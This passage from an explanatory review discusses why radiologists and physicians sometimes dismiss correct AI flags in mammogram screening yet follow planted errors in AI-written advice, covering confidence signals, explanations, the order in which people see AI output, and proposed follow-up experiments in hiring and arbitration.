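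That is a useful gain for little effort, but the trial probably overstates it because the errors were planted. The researchers added them to advice that ChatGPT had written, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models often make the same one, and the traffic light could then show green. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the traffic light, so we can't tell which of them helped.

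Better explanations are another popular remedy, and Warren and colleagues want them so that panels will stop dismissing real cancers. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations that lead a panel to catch more early cancers might also lead it to recall more healthy women, so a test would have to count both to show whether the explanations were an improvement.

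### Why people distrust AI in one setting and follow it in another

Radiologists appear in both groups of studies, so personality or profession can't explain the difference. The set-ups differ in ways that probably can.

The most important difference may be when people saw the AI's output. The British panels looked at the images before they saw the AI's marks, so they already had an opinion to defend. In the planted-error experiments, people could see the advice while they were still making up their minds.

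The AI's track record also differed between the two groups. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study began with ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas a screening panel sees mostly false alarms and gets used to dismissing them. Both groups drew a reasonable lesson from experience but then applied it to cases where it was wrong.

Agreeing with the AI also had different consequences. A physician who adopts ChatGPT's diagnosis saves work, whereas a panel that accepts an AI's flag has to call a healthy-looking woman back for tests. In screening, a human reader has often already called the mammogram normal, so the panel can reject the AI without contradicting a colleague. In the written cases, nobody else had given an opinion.

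These explanations are plausible but untested, since no study here varied them one at a time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* proposes a hiring experiment that would compare people working alone, people who see only the AI's prediction and people who also see the evidence behind it. It would also check whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants or at some levels of confidence. A similar experiment on arbitration could compare arbiters who record their own view before seeing the AI's with arbiters who see the AI's view from the start. If the order explains the difference, the same radiologists should follow planted errors when they see the AI's view first and dismiss its correct flags when they see it last.
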